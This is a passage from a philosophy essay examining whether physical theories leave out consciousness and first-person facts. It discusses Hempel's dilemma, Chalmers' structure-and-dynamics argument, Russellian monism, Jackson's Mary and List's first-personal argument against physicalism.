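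The universe as a whole has no outside observer, so nobody could determine its complete state. But that state includes the position of every grain of dust as well as everything in people's brains, and the theorem is not specific to brains. It is also an odd theorem to cite for the claim that observers are missing from their own descriptions, because in the example A's record fixes only A's own position and leaves B uncertain.

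Breuer did not need the observer to be conscious, either. In *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996), he applied his result to quantum measurement, with an apparatus as the observer. The apparatus cannot determine whether it and the thing it measures are jointly in a quantum combination of several states or in an ordinary statistical mixture of them.

These limits concern exact states, but a theory of the mind would describe how minds work in general, and a system can contain a complete description of its own design. One example is the instruction *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it will print the whole instruction. Programmers can write programs that print their own text in much the same way, called quines after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

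### Observers made of particles

Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, include observers in a physical theory from the start. They studied a simplified world of classical particles, in which a "subject" is any physical system with a feature that can serve as a record. The subject learns about an object when an interaction makes the record depend on the object's state. They worked through 27 cases, varying how much of the subject's own state the record captures, how much information there is about the measuring system's starting state, and whether the subject learns about the object's past, its future or both.

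Gonda and colleagues found that an observer's limits come mainly from knowing too little about how the measuring system started out, rather than too little about itself. If a measurement has to give the same result when repeated, a subject with only partial information about that starting state can learn at most half of an object's variables, even if its record captures its own state completely. It could learn the positions of the object's particles, for example, but not their momenta. With complete information about the starting state, this limit disappears, even for a subject whose record captures only half of its own variables. The two switches behaved similarly, since A's record was informative only when A was sure to have started at 0.

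A subject with too little starting information also can't make up for it by measuring itself. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024), the earlier paper in which the three introduced their toy world, considers a subject that tries to measure the unknown momentum of one of its own parts. The subject needs another part to make the measurement, and that part's momentum is unknown too.

Gonda and colleagues use "first-person description" to mean what a subject can infer from its record and background information. The third-person description gives the exact state of everything. A physicist who uses the model has the third-person description and can calculate from it precisely what each subject can and cannot learn. In this thin sense, a physical theory can include first-person standpoints and their limits. But the subjects are collections of particles, and nothing in the model requires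 them to experience anything.

### The subject as subject

A defender of the omission argument can grant all of this and reply that it concerns the mind only as an object of study. A colleague watching the neuroscientist in the scanner observes a person and a brain, but to the neuroscientist, her mind is also what does the observing. This is closer to what Wittgenstein meant. Having someone else describe her mind does not help, because to that person it would again be an object.

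The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that science can explain this too. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (Realpe-Gómez, 2018) summarises his theory. The brain builds a model of the world and places a model of the person inside it, which gives the world-model a centre. People experience this centre as "I" and do not notice that it is a model, just as someone looking through a clean window sees the bird outside and not the glass.

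Metzinger cites experiments such as the rubber-hand illusion. The experimenter hides a volunteer's hand, places a rubber one in view and strokes both in time. After a minute or two, the volunteer starts to feel the strokes on the rubber hand, as if it were their own. Experimenters can therefore change something quite basic about how a person experiences being a subject, which would be surprising if the subject were entirely beyond the reach of science. But the illusion does not settle whether having a model of oneself is all there is to being a subject. Engineers could presumably give a robot a model of itself at the centre of a model of the world, and people would still disagree about whether it experienced anything.

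Realpe-Gómez himself thinks that however carefully scientists remove their biases, part of the subject remains, if only the capacity to observe from a perspective of one's own. He defines this inner perspective as the opposite of the outer one. If "subject" just means whatever nobody can describe from outside, then no theory can describe a subject from outside, but that follows from the definition, not from any fact about physics. If the word means something more substantial, a defender of step 3 has to say what a physical description would miss. A complete physical description of the neuroscientist in her scanner might fail to convey what the images look like to her, or what she means when she points to the screen and says "that brain is mine". But a description of a patient who had never heard of physics could just as well leave out either of these.

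## What "physical" must mean if consciousness is to fall outside it

Nobody can judge what a physical description would miss without knowing what makes a description physical. According to step 3 of the omission argument, physical theories do not describe conscious reasoning, and according to step 4, physical instruments register only what those theories describe. Whether these steps are true depends on which theories count as physical. Physicists in 1880 had no theory of radioactivity, and physicists in 2200 will presumably have theories that nobody has thought of yet.

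### Hempel's dilemma

Philosophers usually raise this as a problem for physicalists and call it Hempel's dilemma, after Carl Hempel. Gyenis (2025) sets it out in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*. If "physical" means whatever present physics describes, physicalism is very probably false, because present physics is very probably incomplete. A new kind of particle could then refute physicalism without revealing anything about minds. If "physical" means whatever some future physics describes, nobody yet knows what physicalism means, and future physicists might even include minds among their basic items. If it means whatever is described by an ideal physics, defined as one that accounts for everything, physicalism is trivially true.

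The dilemma is at least as awkward for the omission argument. If "physical theories" means present ones, step 3 is plausible, since physics textbooks don't cover pain, but step 4 is false. In 1896 Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts had darkened a photographic plate through its black paper wrapping. The plate had registered a kind of radiation that no theory of the time described. If "physical theories" means those of a finished physics, step 4 looks much safer, because a finished physics would presumably describe anything that can darken a plate or move a needle. But then nobody can justifiably assert step 3, because nobody knows what a finished physics will leave out. The argument needs both steps to be true on the same reading.

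Bokulich (2011) argues in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics* that present physics is good enough to define "physical" in this debate. Physicists expect their theories to fail in extreme conditions, but mental processes lie well within the range where the theories work, so future discoveries should make no difference to the mind-body problem. That would give both sides a definite physics to argue about. A dualist could still object that Bokulich assumes that physics applies to mental processes.

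Gyenis instead proposes that physicalists should claim that if psychology distinguishes between what observers could find in two regions of space and time, physics does too. This claim could be true even if present physics is incomplete, and he expects later theories to preserve the distinctions earlier ones drew. But the claim concerns observable differences, so a defender of the omission argument can accept it and say that it leaves out the differences only a subject can detect.

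Dualists may face Hempel's dilemma too. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *Hempel's Dilemma*, argue that it arises for any theory that explains experience by a deeper structure and may have to change, including dualist theories. Buzaglo (2024), in *Two construals of Hempel's dilemma*, replies that this is true only if the dilemma rests on a general distrust of theories. If it rests on the particular puzzles of current physics, he thinks only physicalists face it.

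### Defining the physical as the non-mental

Another response is to define "physical" without mentioning physics. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, defend defining it as "non-mental". Causal closure then becomes the claim that non-mental effects have sufficient non-mental causes. Future discoveries of new particles and forces would not undermine this claim, as long as the forces were not mental.

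Taken at face value, the definition makes step 3 true far too easily. Pain is mental if anything is, so it could not be physical, and nobody would need to study a brain to find that out. Step 4 would then mean that instruments register only what is not mental. Identity theorists deny exactly that, so the defender still needs an argument for step 4.

Montero and Papineau see the danger, so by "non-mental" they mean "not *sui generis* mental", that is, not mental in some basic way of its own. On this definition, a pain that consisted of nerve impulses would be both mental and physical. Montero had already recast the mind-body problem along these lines in 2001, as that of finding a place for the mind in a world that is "at its most fundamental level entirely nonmental" (quoted in Closer to Truth's *Montero's Incomplete Post-Physicalism*). To put consciousness outside the physical so defined,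 a defender of the omission argument would have to show that consciousness is fundamental, and the definition does not help with that.

Montero and Papineau, by contrast, argue that there are probably no basic mental causes, because physiologists have studied living bodies closely for two centuries without finding any. They admit that failing to find something is not always good evidence against it, just as someone who has only been in the cellar during the day can't conclude that there are no bats there. But they point out that no other kind of investigation has found such causes either. *The Via Negativa* (2010) objects that this reasoning begs the question in favour of physicalism. One could support this objection by arguing that a physiologist who found a basic mental cause might have called it a new physical force.

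People who think science leaves out consciousness can also rely too heavily on a definition. In *Thoughts on the Scientific Study of Phenomenal Consciousness* (2020), the psychologist Stan Klein quotes Matthieu Ricard and Trinh Xuan Thuan, who say that if people define the field of science as what they can physically study, measure and calculate, they leave out everything experienced in the first person "right from the start". But this follows only if nobody can measure experience. If a toothache is a brain process, scientists can measure it, and the definition doesn't exclude it.

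### Structure and change

A better argument for exclusion starts from a feature that all physical theories seem to share. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that physicists know how things are related but not what they are like in themselves. He reached this view by thinking about perception. If someone hears notes of different pitch, their causes must differ in some way, and those causes presumably form a series that matches the notes. The listener can infer nothing else about what the causes are like. *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, by Demopoulos and Friedman, quotes Russell's conclusion that people should adopt "complete agnosticism" about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties.

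The astronomer Arthur Eddington, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* counts among the pioneers of such views, illustrated the point in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928) with an exam question about an elephant sliding down a grassy hillside. The student replaces the elephant with a mass of two tons, read off a weighing machine, and the hillside with an angle, read off a protractor. The calculation uses only these readings.

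Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, turns this idea into an argument with three premises:

A. Physical theories describe the world only in terms of structure and dynamics.

B. Whatever people can deduce from a description of structure and dynamics is itself about structure and dynamics.

C. Truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.

It follows that nobody could deduce a truth about consciousness from a physical theory. "Structure" covers how things are arranged in space and time, and in the more abstract mathematical spaces that physicists use. "Dynamics" covers how the arrangement changes. To say that something has mass, for instance, is to say how it resists acceleration. Chalmers supports premise B by pointing out that physics can yield surprising results about chemistry, and chemistry about biology, but these results are still about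 how things are arranged and what they do. As for premise C, a dentist could know exactly how the signals travel from a bad tooth and what they make the patient do, and apparently still not know how the toothache feels.

Chalmers means premise A to cover future physics as well, which would avoid Hempel's dilemma. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new laws of change, but nothing of a different kind. He expects this to continue, because physicists introduce new properties to explain how things behave. He allows that physicists might one day include consciousness among their basic items. Consciousness would still be irreducible, as Chalmers thinks it is, but step 3 of the omission argument would be false, because a physical theory would describe consciousness.

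Experiences have structure too. For example, orange looks more like red than like blue. Chalmers replies that this likeness is in how the colours look, and is not formal or spatial. He seems right that the structure alone doesn't capture the experience, because someone who had never seen colours could learn every such comparison from a chart and still not know what orange looks like.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only about what people can deduce. Many identity theorists accept it, and say that people have a special way of thinking about their own experiences, which hides the fact that these are brain processes. Chalmers replies that other scientific identities can be deduced from the physical facts. Someone who knew all those facts could work out, for example, that the liquid in rivers and lakes is H₂O. He argues that nobody could work out in the same way that a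 brain process is a pain, so identity theorists have to accept the link as a basic principle, much like a fundamental law of nature, while calling it an identity. He considers this closer to assuming the identity than to establishing it.

He has identified a real drawback of the identity theory, but not a contradiction in it. A physical theory might describe a pain even if no one could tell from the theory that it was a pain. The argument from structure therefore doesn't show that pains are missing from the content of physical theory, let alone that they are outside the physical world, unless a defender adds that pains cannot be brain processes.

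### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman soon challenged Russell's version of the argument in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He asked how much people would know about the world if they knew only its structure. He explained structure with a map of acquaintances, which has a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone.

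Suppose all anyone knows about three objects, say a teapot, a key and a candle, is that some relation links one of them to each of the other two but does not link those two to each other. Such a relation is bound to exist, because one can define it as the relation that holds between the teapot and the key, between the teapot and the candle, and between no other pair. One can define a relation for any other pattern of links in the same way, such as one that links all three objects or only the key and the candle. So all anyone knows is how many objects there are. Newman argued that the same goes for the whole world, however many things it contains.

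It would be different if someone said that one of the objects *touches* the other two, which do not touch each other. That claim could easily be false, so it is informative. But to understand it, people have to know what touching is, which is more than knowing a structure.

Newman called relations defined by listing pairs "fictitious", and he showed that ruling them out does not help. If we name the teapot *a*, the key *β* and the candle *γ*, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links the teapot to the other two, but not those two to each other. This relation is trivial but not fictitious. To exclude trivial relations, Russell would have needed some way of telling which relations are important, and he could hardly do that if he knew nothing about them except which things they link.

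In a letter to Newman that April, which Demopoulos and Friedman quote, Russell admitted that his claim was "either false or trivial" and said he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. He explained that he had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events can be connected in space and time, and that people can perceive this sort of connection.

Not everyone thinks Russell should have conceded to Newman. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that Newman never showed structural knowledge to be uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, thinks the answer depends on how one reads Russell. People know little more than how many things there are if they know only that some relations fit the theory, but they know a good deal if they know the structure of the relations that actually hold between those things.

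Chalmers can largely avoid Newman's objection, because by "structure" he means arrangement in space and time and how things affect one another. But this raises the question of how people come to understand those relations. Newman had noticed that once Russell accepted that people know one such relation directly, critics could ask why people could not know other things about the physical world directly too.

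Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers have found a related difficulty in Chalmers's work. Elsewhere he defines spatial terms by the role spatial things play in causing spatial experiences. If "round" means roughly "of the kind that causes experiences of roundness", then a truth about shape can imply a truth about experience, which the argument from structure was supposed to rule out. Roelofs replies in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that a small and independently reasonable change to the premise avoids this result. Even so, stating what physics describes without mentioning anyone's experience is harder than it first looked.

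### Consciousness in the gap

If physics does not describe what things are in themselves, consciousness might be part of what it leaves out, as Russellian monism proposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, supporters of this view hold that physics describes only structure and dynamics, that other properties underlie these, and that those properties may at least partly make up consciousness. For example, physicists can say that electrons repel one another, but not what an electron is apart from what it does. It might have a very simple experience, or a property that is not an experience but helps to make one up when enough particles come together in the right way.

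Whether this is a form of physicalism depends on the definition. *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables* points out that it isn't if physicalism means that physics describes reality completely. But Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*, note that the theory also has a physicalist version. For example, a philosopher could say that the word "mass" refers to whatever in things resists acceleration, even though physicists never say what that is.

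Chalmers finds Russellian monism attractive because it gives consciousness a causal role without changing the laws of physics. Causal closure can hold, and consciousness comes from the inner nature of the things that obey the laws. Russellian monists agree with step 3 of the omission argument, that physics fails to describe consciousness. But their view makes step 5, that no instrument can register consciousness at all, harder to defend. If experience is what underlies mass, then a bathroom scale responds to experience. No one can tell this from the scale, but that is a weaker claim than step 5.

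The main difficulty for Russellian monism is the combination problem, which goes back to an example the psychologist William James gave in 1890. Twelve men are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand together, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. It is just as hard to see how billions of tiny experiences in a brain could add up to one person hearing a tune. We understand how bricks make a wall, since they only have to be put in place, but nobody knows of comparable rules for combining experiences. Starting with properties that are not yet experiences doesn't remove the problem, because something still has to turn them into a single point of view.

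Some Russellian monists try to avoid the combination problem by saying that whole brain states, rather than particles, have an inner nature. Chalmers replies that if the particles already settle everything that happens, the inner nature of a brain state would have no effects of its own. He calls the combination problem "easily the most serious" problem for the view, and leaves open whether anyone can solve it. He also says that no evidence counts against Russellian monism, which is true, but no experiment seems to support it either.

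### Debts, tigers and life

A critic of step 3 can also object that physics can lack a word for something without leaving the thing out. The equations of physics do not mention tigers, yet few people think that tigers lie beyond nature. In *Mindfulness*, a review of Nagel's *Mind and Cosmos*, Scialabba (2016) finds it odd that Nagel overlooks such "obvious non-physical facts" as contracts and debts. A photograph of a loan agreement can show the signatures but not the debt. But most physicalists would say that the debt exists because of what people wrote, said and did, and that a perfect physical copy of the world would contain the same debts.

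Chalmers agrees that almost all facts follow logically from the physical facts, and a section of *The Conscious Mind* is called "Almost everything is logically supervenient on the physical". Someone who knew where every particle in a forest was, and how it was moving, could in principle work out that a large striped animal was stalking a deer, even if the word "tiger" had never come up. Facts about debts are a little harder to work out this way, because borrowers usually understand what they are agreeing to, and that understanding may involve consciousness.

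This answers the quick argument that physics leaves out pain because physicists have no word for it, but not the argument from structure. In that argument, Chalmers claims that nobody could deduce pain from a physical description, even in principle. His critics therefore often turn to the history of biology, where people once made similar claims about life.

Vitalists thought that physics and chemistry could not account for living things. In 1891, the biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a smaller but complete larva. He could not imagine a machine that would do that if cut in half, and he came to believe that a non-physical principle guides the embryo. Biologists have since explained a great deal about embryonic development without appealing to such a principle. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests that a vitalist might have insisted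 that a "hard problem" of life remained even after biologists had explained everything that living things do. That would have been a mistake, and Dennett thinks people make the same mistake about consciousness.

Chalmers replies that vitalists argued differently. They wanted to know how living things grow, reproduce and repair themselves, and they doubted that any physical mechanism could do these things. Driesch, for instance, was puzzled by what the embryo did. Biologists answered the vitalists' question by finding the mechanisms. The philosopher C. D. Broad, himself a vitalist, held in 1925 that being alive just means behaving in certain ways, but he did not think the same about being conscious.

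The philosopher Paul Churchland also compares consciousness to light. Someone in Goethe's time might have doubted that physics could ever explain luminescence. Chalmers answers that once physicists had explained what light does, only the experience of seeing it would have been left over, and that experience is what the dispute is about.

Chalmers is right about the history, and the comparison with vitalism is weaker than it first appears. It still shows that people are poor judges of what physical mechanisms can do. But a critic needs a further reason to think there is nothing to explain about consciousness except what it does. Some critics try to supply one by explaining why people *believe* there is something more. If a brain would produce that belief whether or not it was true, perhaps only the belief needs explaining.

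Chalmers accepts that this might leave an outside observer with no reason to believe in anything more. He denies that it would affect each person's reason in their own case, which he says comes from "a sort of observation" rather than argument. Premise C, and with it the case for step 3, therefore depends on the first-person detection described in step 6. Anyone who doubts that people can tell by introspection that their experiences are more than functions has little reason to accept the premise. Physicalists who do accept it have to defend an identity that nobody could deduce from physics, mainly because consciousness would otherwise be hard to fit into a world where physical causes seem to be enough.

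Much of reasoning, however, looks more like life than like pain. Someone who works out that 91 is 7 times 13 has done something, and it makes sense to ask what mechanism did it. Chalmers himself thinks that if physical facts imply anything about what a person believes, they do so only in the functional sense of "believes". The argument from structure therefore gives no reason to think that physics leaves out this side of reasoning, although physics may leave out what it is like to think, and perhaps what makes an inference good.

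## Are there facts that can be stated only in the first person?

Someone who reads that a hill is steep and someone who cycles up it may know the same fact in different ways. Perhaps a dentist with a complete physical description of a toothache likewise knows the same facts as the patient, but in a different way. Step 3 of the omission argument would then be false, because the dentist's description would already describe the toothache. But perhaps the patient knows a fact that no impersonal description could contain. The best-known thought experiments about this involve a bat and a scientist called Mary.

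### The bat

Most bats find their way around by shrieking and listening for the echoes. They can judge the size, shape and distance of things this way roughly as well as people can by looking, but no human sense works like it. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, tried imagining that he had webbed arms, caught insects in his mouth and hung upside down in an attic all day. This told him only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat, and he wanted to know what it is like for the bat. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

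1. To grasp what a bat's experience is like, one has to be able to take up the bat's point of view, at least roughly.
2. Scientists who cannot take up the bat's point of view can still grasp all the physical facts about its brain.
3. So grasping the physical facts is not enough to grasp what the bat's experience is like.

In support of premise 2, Nagel points out that a Martian with no sense of sight could understand lightning. The flash people see is lightning's effect on them, so a physicist can set it aside and study the electrical discharge. Someone studying an experience cannot set aside how it seems to its subject, because that is what they are trying to explain.

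The conclusion is about what people can grasp, so it doesn't show that anything in the bat is non-physical. Nagel thought it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false. He imagined someone who locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there a few weeks later. If nobody has opened the safe, that person has good reason to think the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but may have no idea how that is possible. Physicalists could similarly have good reason to think that experiences are brain processes without understanding how they could be.

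Nagel's bat example doesn't give much support to step 7 either. By a point of view, Nagel means a type rather than something that belongs to one individual, so anyone similar enough can adopt it. He adds in a footnote that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and that anyone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. On this view, someone could know what a bat's experience is like by resembling a bat closely enough, without being one.

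### What Mary learns

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson introduced Mary in 1982. She has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned about the world from black-and-white books and television. She knows everything physical there is to know about how people see colours. According to the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she even knows how light from the sky acts on the retina and eventually makes the vocal cords produce the sentence "The sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out the argument like this:

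1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, because seeing colours for herself teaches her something new about them.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physicalist's account leaves out.

The argument is about other people's experiences because there were no facts about Mary's own experience of the tomato for her to know before she had it. Everyone agrees that this experience is new to her. Jackson claims that she also discovers what other people had been experiencing all along when they looked at tomatoes. He doesn't think she could have worked this out in her room by being more logical. The argument doesn't depend on whether she could have imagined red, since someone who knew what it was like would have no need to imagine it.

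Paul Churchland objected that if the argument refuted physicalism, it would refute dualism as well. Suppose a dualist had appeared on Mary's television and explained all about "ectoplasm" and the laws it obeys. Mary would still learn something from seeing the tomato. Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures could cover all of physics but not everything dualists believe in, because dualists believe in qualities of experience that a lecture cannot convey.

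That is a fair answer to Churchland, but it assumes that a lecture can convey every physical fact. The philosophers Tim Crane and Robert Howell deny this, as Christian List explains in *The first-personal argument against physicalism* (2023). They hold that people can learn some physical facts only by having a certain experience, so Mary could not have learned them from a book. List objects that this goes beyond ordinary physicalism. But Howell accepts that the physical facts fix all the others, which is how List himself defines physicalism.

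### An ability or an old fact

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agreed that Mary gains something important, but they thought it was the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red. Someone who learns to whistle likewise need not learn any new fact about whistling. They therefore rejected the assumption, spelled out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, that Mary's new knowledge includes knowledge of truths.

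Jackson replied by imagining that Mary had once heard a lecture on whether anybody can know what other people experience. When she sees the tomato, she thinks she now knows more about other people's experiences, but then she remembers the lecture and begins to doubt this. Her abilities stay the same while she doubts, so Jackson argued that her doubt must be about whether she has learned a fact. He admitted that this was not a proof.

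The philosopher Earl Conee raised a simpler difficulty. Some people cannot form mental images. If Mary were one of them, she would still know what red looks like while staring at the tomato, even though she could not imagine it. So it seems she can have the knowledge without at least one of the abilities.

Many physicalists therefore accept that Mary gains knowledge and say that she comes to know an old fact under a new concept. Brian Loar's example was a hiker in the desert who notices an unfamiliar plant and learns to recognise others like it. The hiker can think "there's another of those" without knowing the plant's name or anything about its biology. A botanist who has only read about the species thinks of the same plants in a different way. Loar thought people use concepts like the hiker's to recognise their own experiences. Philosophers call these concepts "phenomenal concepts".

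David Papineau has suggested that a phenomenal concept contains an example of the experience it refers to, much as people can refer to a word by putting the word itself in quotation marks. Mary had no such example in her room, so she could not ask whether other people's experiences are like *this*. Now that she has left, she can ask, but the answer may be a fact about brains that she has known for years.

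Chalmers replied to this strategy in 2007 with a dilemma. He asked whether we can coherently conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has phenomenal concepts. If we can, then physics does not explain those concepts, and physicalists are relying on something as mysterious as what they set out to explain. If we can't, then even a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person with no experiences, would have phenomenal concepts. But a zombie Mary would not find out what red looks like when she left her room, because nothing looks like anything to her. So having the concepts cannot explain the real Mary's discovery.

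The philosopher Katalin Balog accepts that physics does not seem to explain phenomenal concepts. If these concepts are partly made of experiences, people who think about them in physical terms will notice the same gap that they notice between physics and experience, and for the same reason. This is consistent, but it will satisfy only someone who already has other grounds for thinking that experiences are physical. Loar's reply shows how physicalism could be true even though Mary is surprised, but it does not show that physicalism is true.

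### Jackson changes his mind

By the late 1990s, Jackson no longer accepted his own argument. He had thought that the qualities Mary discovers have no effect on the physical world. But people remember what red is like because seeing red has left a trace in their memories, and something with no effects could not have left it. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson concluded that he had no good reason to think that Mary learns "something new about how things are". He still took seriously the idea, much like Russell's, that science reveals little about what things are in themselves. He hoped this idea was wrong, and he did not think it could save the argument about Mary.

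Jackson then had to explain why it seems so obvious that Mary learns a new fact. In *Mind and Illusion*, he suggested that when people see red, their experience represents the world as a certain way, and that they mistake this for awareness of a special quality in the experience itself.

Physicalists have welcomed Jackson's change of mind, but his point about memory applies only to qualities that have no effects. A Russellian monist, who thinks that experience is part of what underlies physical causes, can agree that experiences affect memory and still say that Mary learned something new.

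### Goff and Veit

One such philosopher is the panpsychist Philip Goff. Walter Veit (2026), in *Is consciousness everywhere?*, had criticised panpsychists for wanting to treat consciousness as a fundamental feature of reality. In February 2026 he published another reply to Goff, who answered in the comments, and they argued for five days. Veit collected the exchange that December in *My Debate With Philip Goff*.

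Goff first conceded that people can be wrong about their own experiences and cannot tell from their own case what consciousness is like in every other creature. But he asked whether a neuroscientist who had been blind from birth would ever know what it is like to see red. Veit answered that she would know more about it than a blind person who had read no science, just as Donald Griffin and other bat researchers know more than most of us about what it is like to be a bat. Goff agreed that she could learn a lot about the structure of colour experience, but thought she would still not know the quality of red.

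Veit also argued that if, as Goff claims, scientists fail to explain pain because they never describe its inner nature, then they have not explained anything else either. Goff could accept this, because Russellian monists say much the same about electrons. When Veit explained the unpleasantness of pain by its value for survival, Goff replied that this explains where the feeling came from but not what it is.

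Veit did not think either of them had won. They largely agree that the blind neuroscientist could learn something about seeing red without learning everything, but they disagree about what her remaining ignorance shows. Goff thinks a pain is defined by how it feels, much as a triangle is defined by having three sides, and that people know more or less what a pain is when they feel it. If he is right, a patient who feels a pain ought to be able to tell whether it is a brain process, and Loar's hiker is a bad comparison, because nobody learns what a plant is just by recognising it. Physicalists usually answer that people can pick out a pain by feeling it without learning everything about what it is. Goff finds this very implausible, but neither thought experiment shows it is false.

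### Sugar, gods and maps

Mary's discovery has little to do with the word "I". If she learns a fact about how tomatoes look to other people, anybody else who has seen a tomato can know it too. A better candidate for a fact that only one person could state comes from an example the philosopher John Perry published in 1979. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realised that he was following himself, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his trolley.

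Perry had known all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. If he had forgotten who he was, learning that John Perry was making a mess would not have helped. It seems he needed the thought "*I* am making a mess", and that no description of the shopper could have replaced it.

Lewis gave a more extreme example in the same year. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while another lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know every impersonal truth about their world, including where each god lives and what he throws, but neither knows which of the two he is.

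Ismael has compared this kind of ignorance to having a complete map with no "you are here" mark. Adding the mark would help a lost walker, but it would add nothing to what the map shows about the land. If the parks department puts copies on signboards at three car parks, each copy needs its mark in a different place, although the hills and rivers are the same. A complete map would even show the three signboards, and would leave out only which one the walker is looking at.

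Finding this out can still greatly change what someone does. A security guard watching Perry could probably have seen the moment he understood. Ismael (2022) argues in *Why physics should care about the mind* that any feature of the mind that affects how bodies move can be detected through that effect, and that physicists can describe it by the role it plays. Perry's new thought is detectable in this way because it made him stop walking.

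Locating oneself also does not seem to require consciousness. A phone with a complete map but no satellite signal cannot show its own position. When the signal returns, it can, but few people would say that the phone has acquired a first-person standpoint.

### List's argument

List nonetheless thinks that facts about "I" are real facts and that they refute physicalism:

1. Some facts about experience are first-personal, such as the fact that *I* am seeing a red tomato.
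2. Physical facts are third-personal.
3. Third-personal facts do not fix the first-personal ones.
4. So the physical facts do not fix all the facts about experience, and physicalism is false.

This argument does not depend on what Mary could have worked out or on what anyone can conceive, so a physicalist can't answer it by saying that some facts are too hard to deduce.

For premise 3, List distinguishes worlds from *centred* worlds. A centred world is a pair consisting of a world and someone in it. Let *w* be the world of Lewis's two gods, A, who throws manna, and B, who does not. An impersonal statement such as "the god on the tallest mountain throws manna" is true or false of *w* as a whole. But "I throw manna" is true of the pair (*w*, A) and false of (*w*, B). Both pairs contain the same world, so a complete list of impersonal truths cannot distinguish them.

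Premise 1 is far more controversial. On the usual view, when List says "I am in Munich", he states the same fact as anyone who says that List is in Munich, only in a different way. List replies that this leaves out something about the world as each of us finds it. He cites a passage in which Nagel imagines describing everyone in the world, including Thomas Nagel, without using words like "I". The description would include all of Nagel's thoughts and feelings, but not the fact that "I am Thomas Nagel". The philosopher Giovanni Merlo says, with some embarrassment, that any book about the world as he found it would be incomplete unless Giovanni was the main character.

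But words like "now" work in the same way. A complete history of the universe could include the date of every event but not which date is today's, and few people would conclude that today's date is non-physical. List accepts that "it is currently 2024" is not a first-personal fact, and he thinks facts about experience are much richer. Chalmers likewise calls the fact that he is David Chalmers "thin" compared with the facts about consciousness.

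But List's premise 3 seems to be about the thin kind. If the impersonal facts include everything about what List experiences, the only thing they don't settle is whether I am List. A reason to think they leave out his experiences would have to come from another argument, such as the one about Mary. The example of the gods doesn't give such a reason, since it would work just as well if their experiences were brain processes.

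List's argument is about experience, and he is willing to grant that the physical facts fix people's beliefs, desires and preferences. One could also say that a complete description of everyone doing arithmetic leaves out which of them is me, but whether a sum is correct does not depend on who did it.

### One coherent world

In 2005 the philosopher Kit Fine examined the idea that there are first-personal facts by extending a puzzle about time. Someone who believes that there is a real fact about which moment is present has to explain what becomes of that fact at other moments. Fine saw that first-personal facts raise the same problem, because each person is "I" from their own standpoint. He called the view that reality includes such facts "first-personal realism", though he did not endorse it.

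In *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, DeBrota and List (2026) develop Fine's problem into a proof that three claims cannot all be true. The first is a form of first-personal realism, which says that reality includes some first-personal facts for every conscious subject. The second is that there is more than one conscious subject. The third, which they call "objectivism", is that there is only one world, the facts in any world are consistent with one another, and every fact holds absolutely, not just relative to something. "Carbon dioxide contains two oxygen atoms" states an absolute fact, whereas "carbon dioxide contains more oxygen atoms" is true only relative to something else with fewer.

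The proof uses the computer screen that List had in front of him:

1. List is seeing a beige computer screen. By first-personal realism, reality includes the fact "I am seeing a beige computer screen".
2. There is another subject, who is not seeing one. So reality also includes the fact "I am not seeing a beige computer screen".
3. Both facts hold absolutely, so one cannot add "for List" to the first or "for the other person" to the second.
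4. Without those additions, the two facts contradict each other.
5. If there is only one world, it contains both facts and is inconsistent. If every world is consistent, no single world contains both.

The impersonal versions are compatible, because List can see a beige screen while somebody else does not. One might try to reconcile the first-personal versions too, since "I" refers to a different person in each, but DeBrota and List would say that this turns them back into impersonal facts about two people. Anyone who believes in irreducibly first-personal facts cannot reconcile them that way.

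Any two of the three claims are compatible, so rejecting any one of them resolves the conflict. One option is to deny that other conscious subjects exist. DeBrota and List find a view of this kind in the work of Caspar Hare and accept that it is consistent. Fine thought it "metaphysically preposterous" that his own standpoint, rather than anyone else's, should be the standpoint of reality.

Another option is to make first-personal facts relative, which keeps a single consistent world. It could be true relative to List that "I am seeing a beige computer screen" and false relative to someone else, just as it can be noon in London but not in New York. DeBrota and List object that I could not work out which person I am from a complete table of what is true relative to List, to DeBrota and to everyone else. Fine worried instead that the facts would have to be relative to a self outside the world,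 which he considered "barely intelligible".
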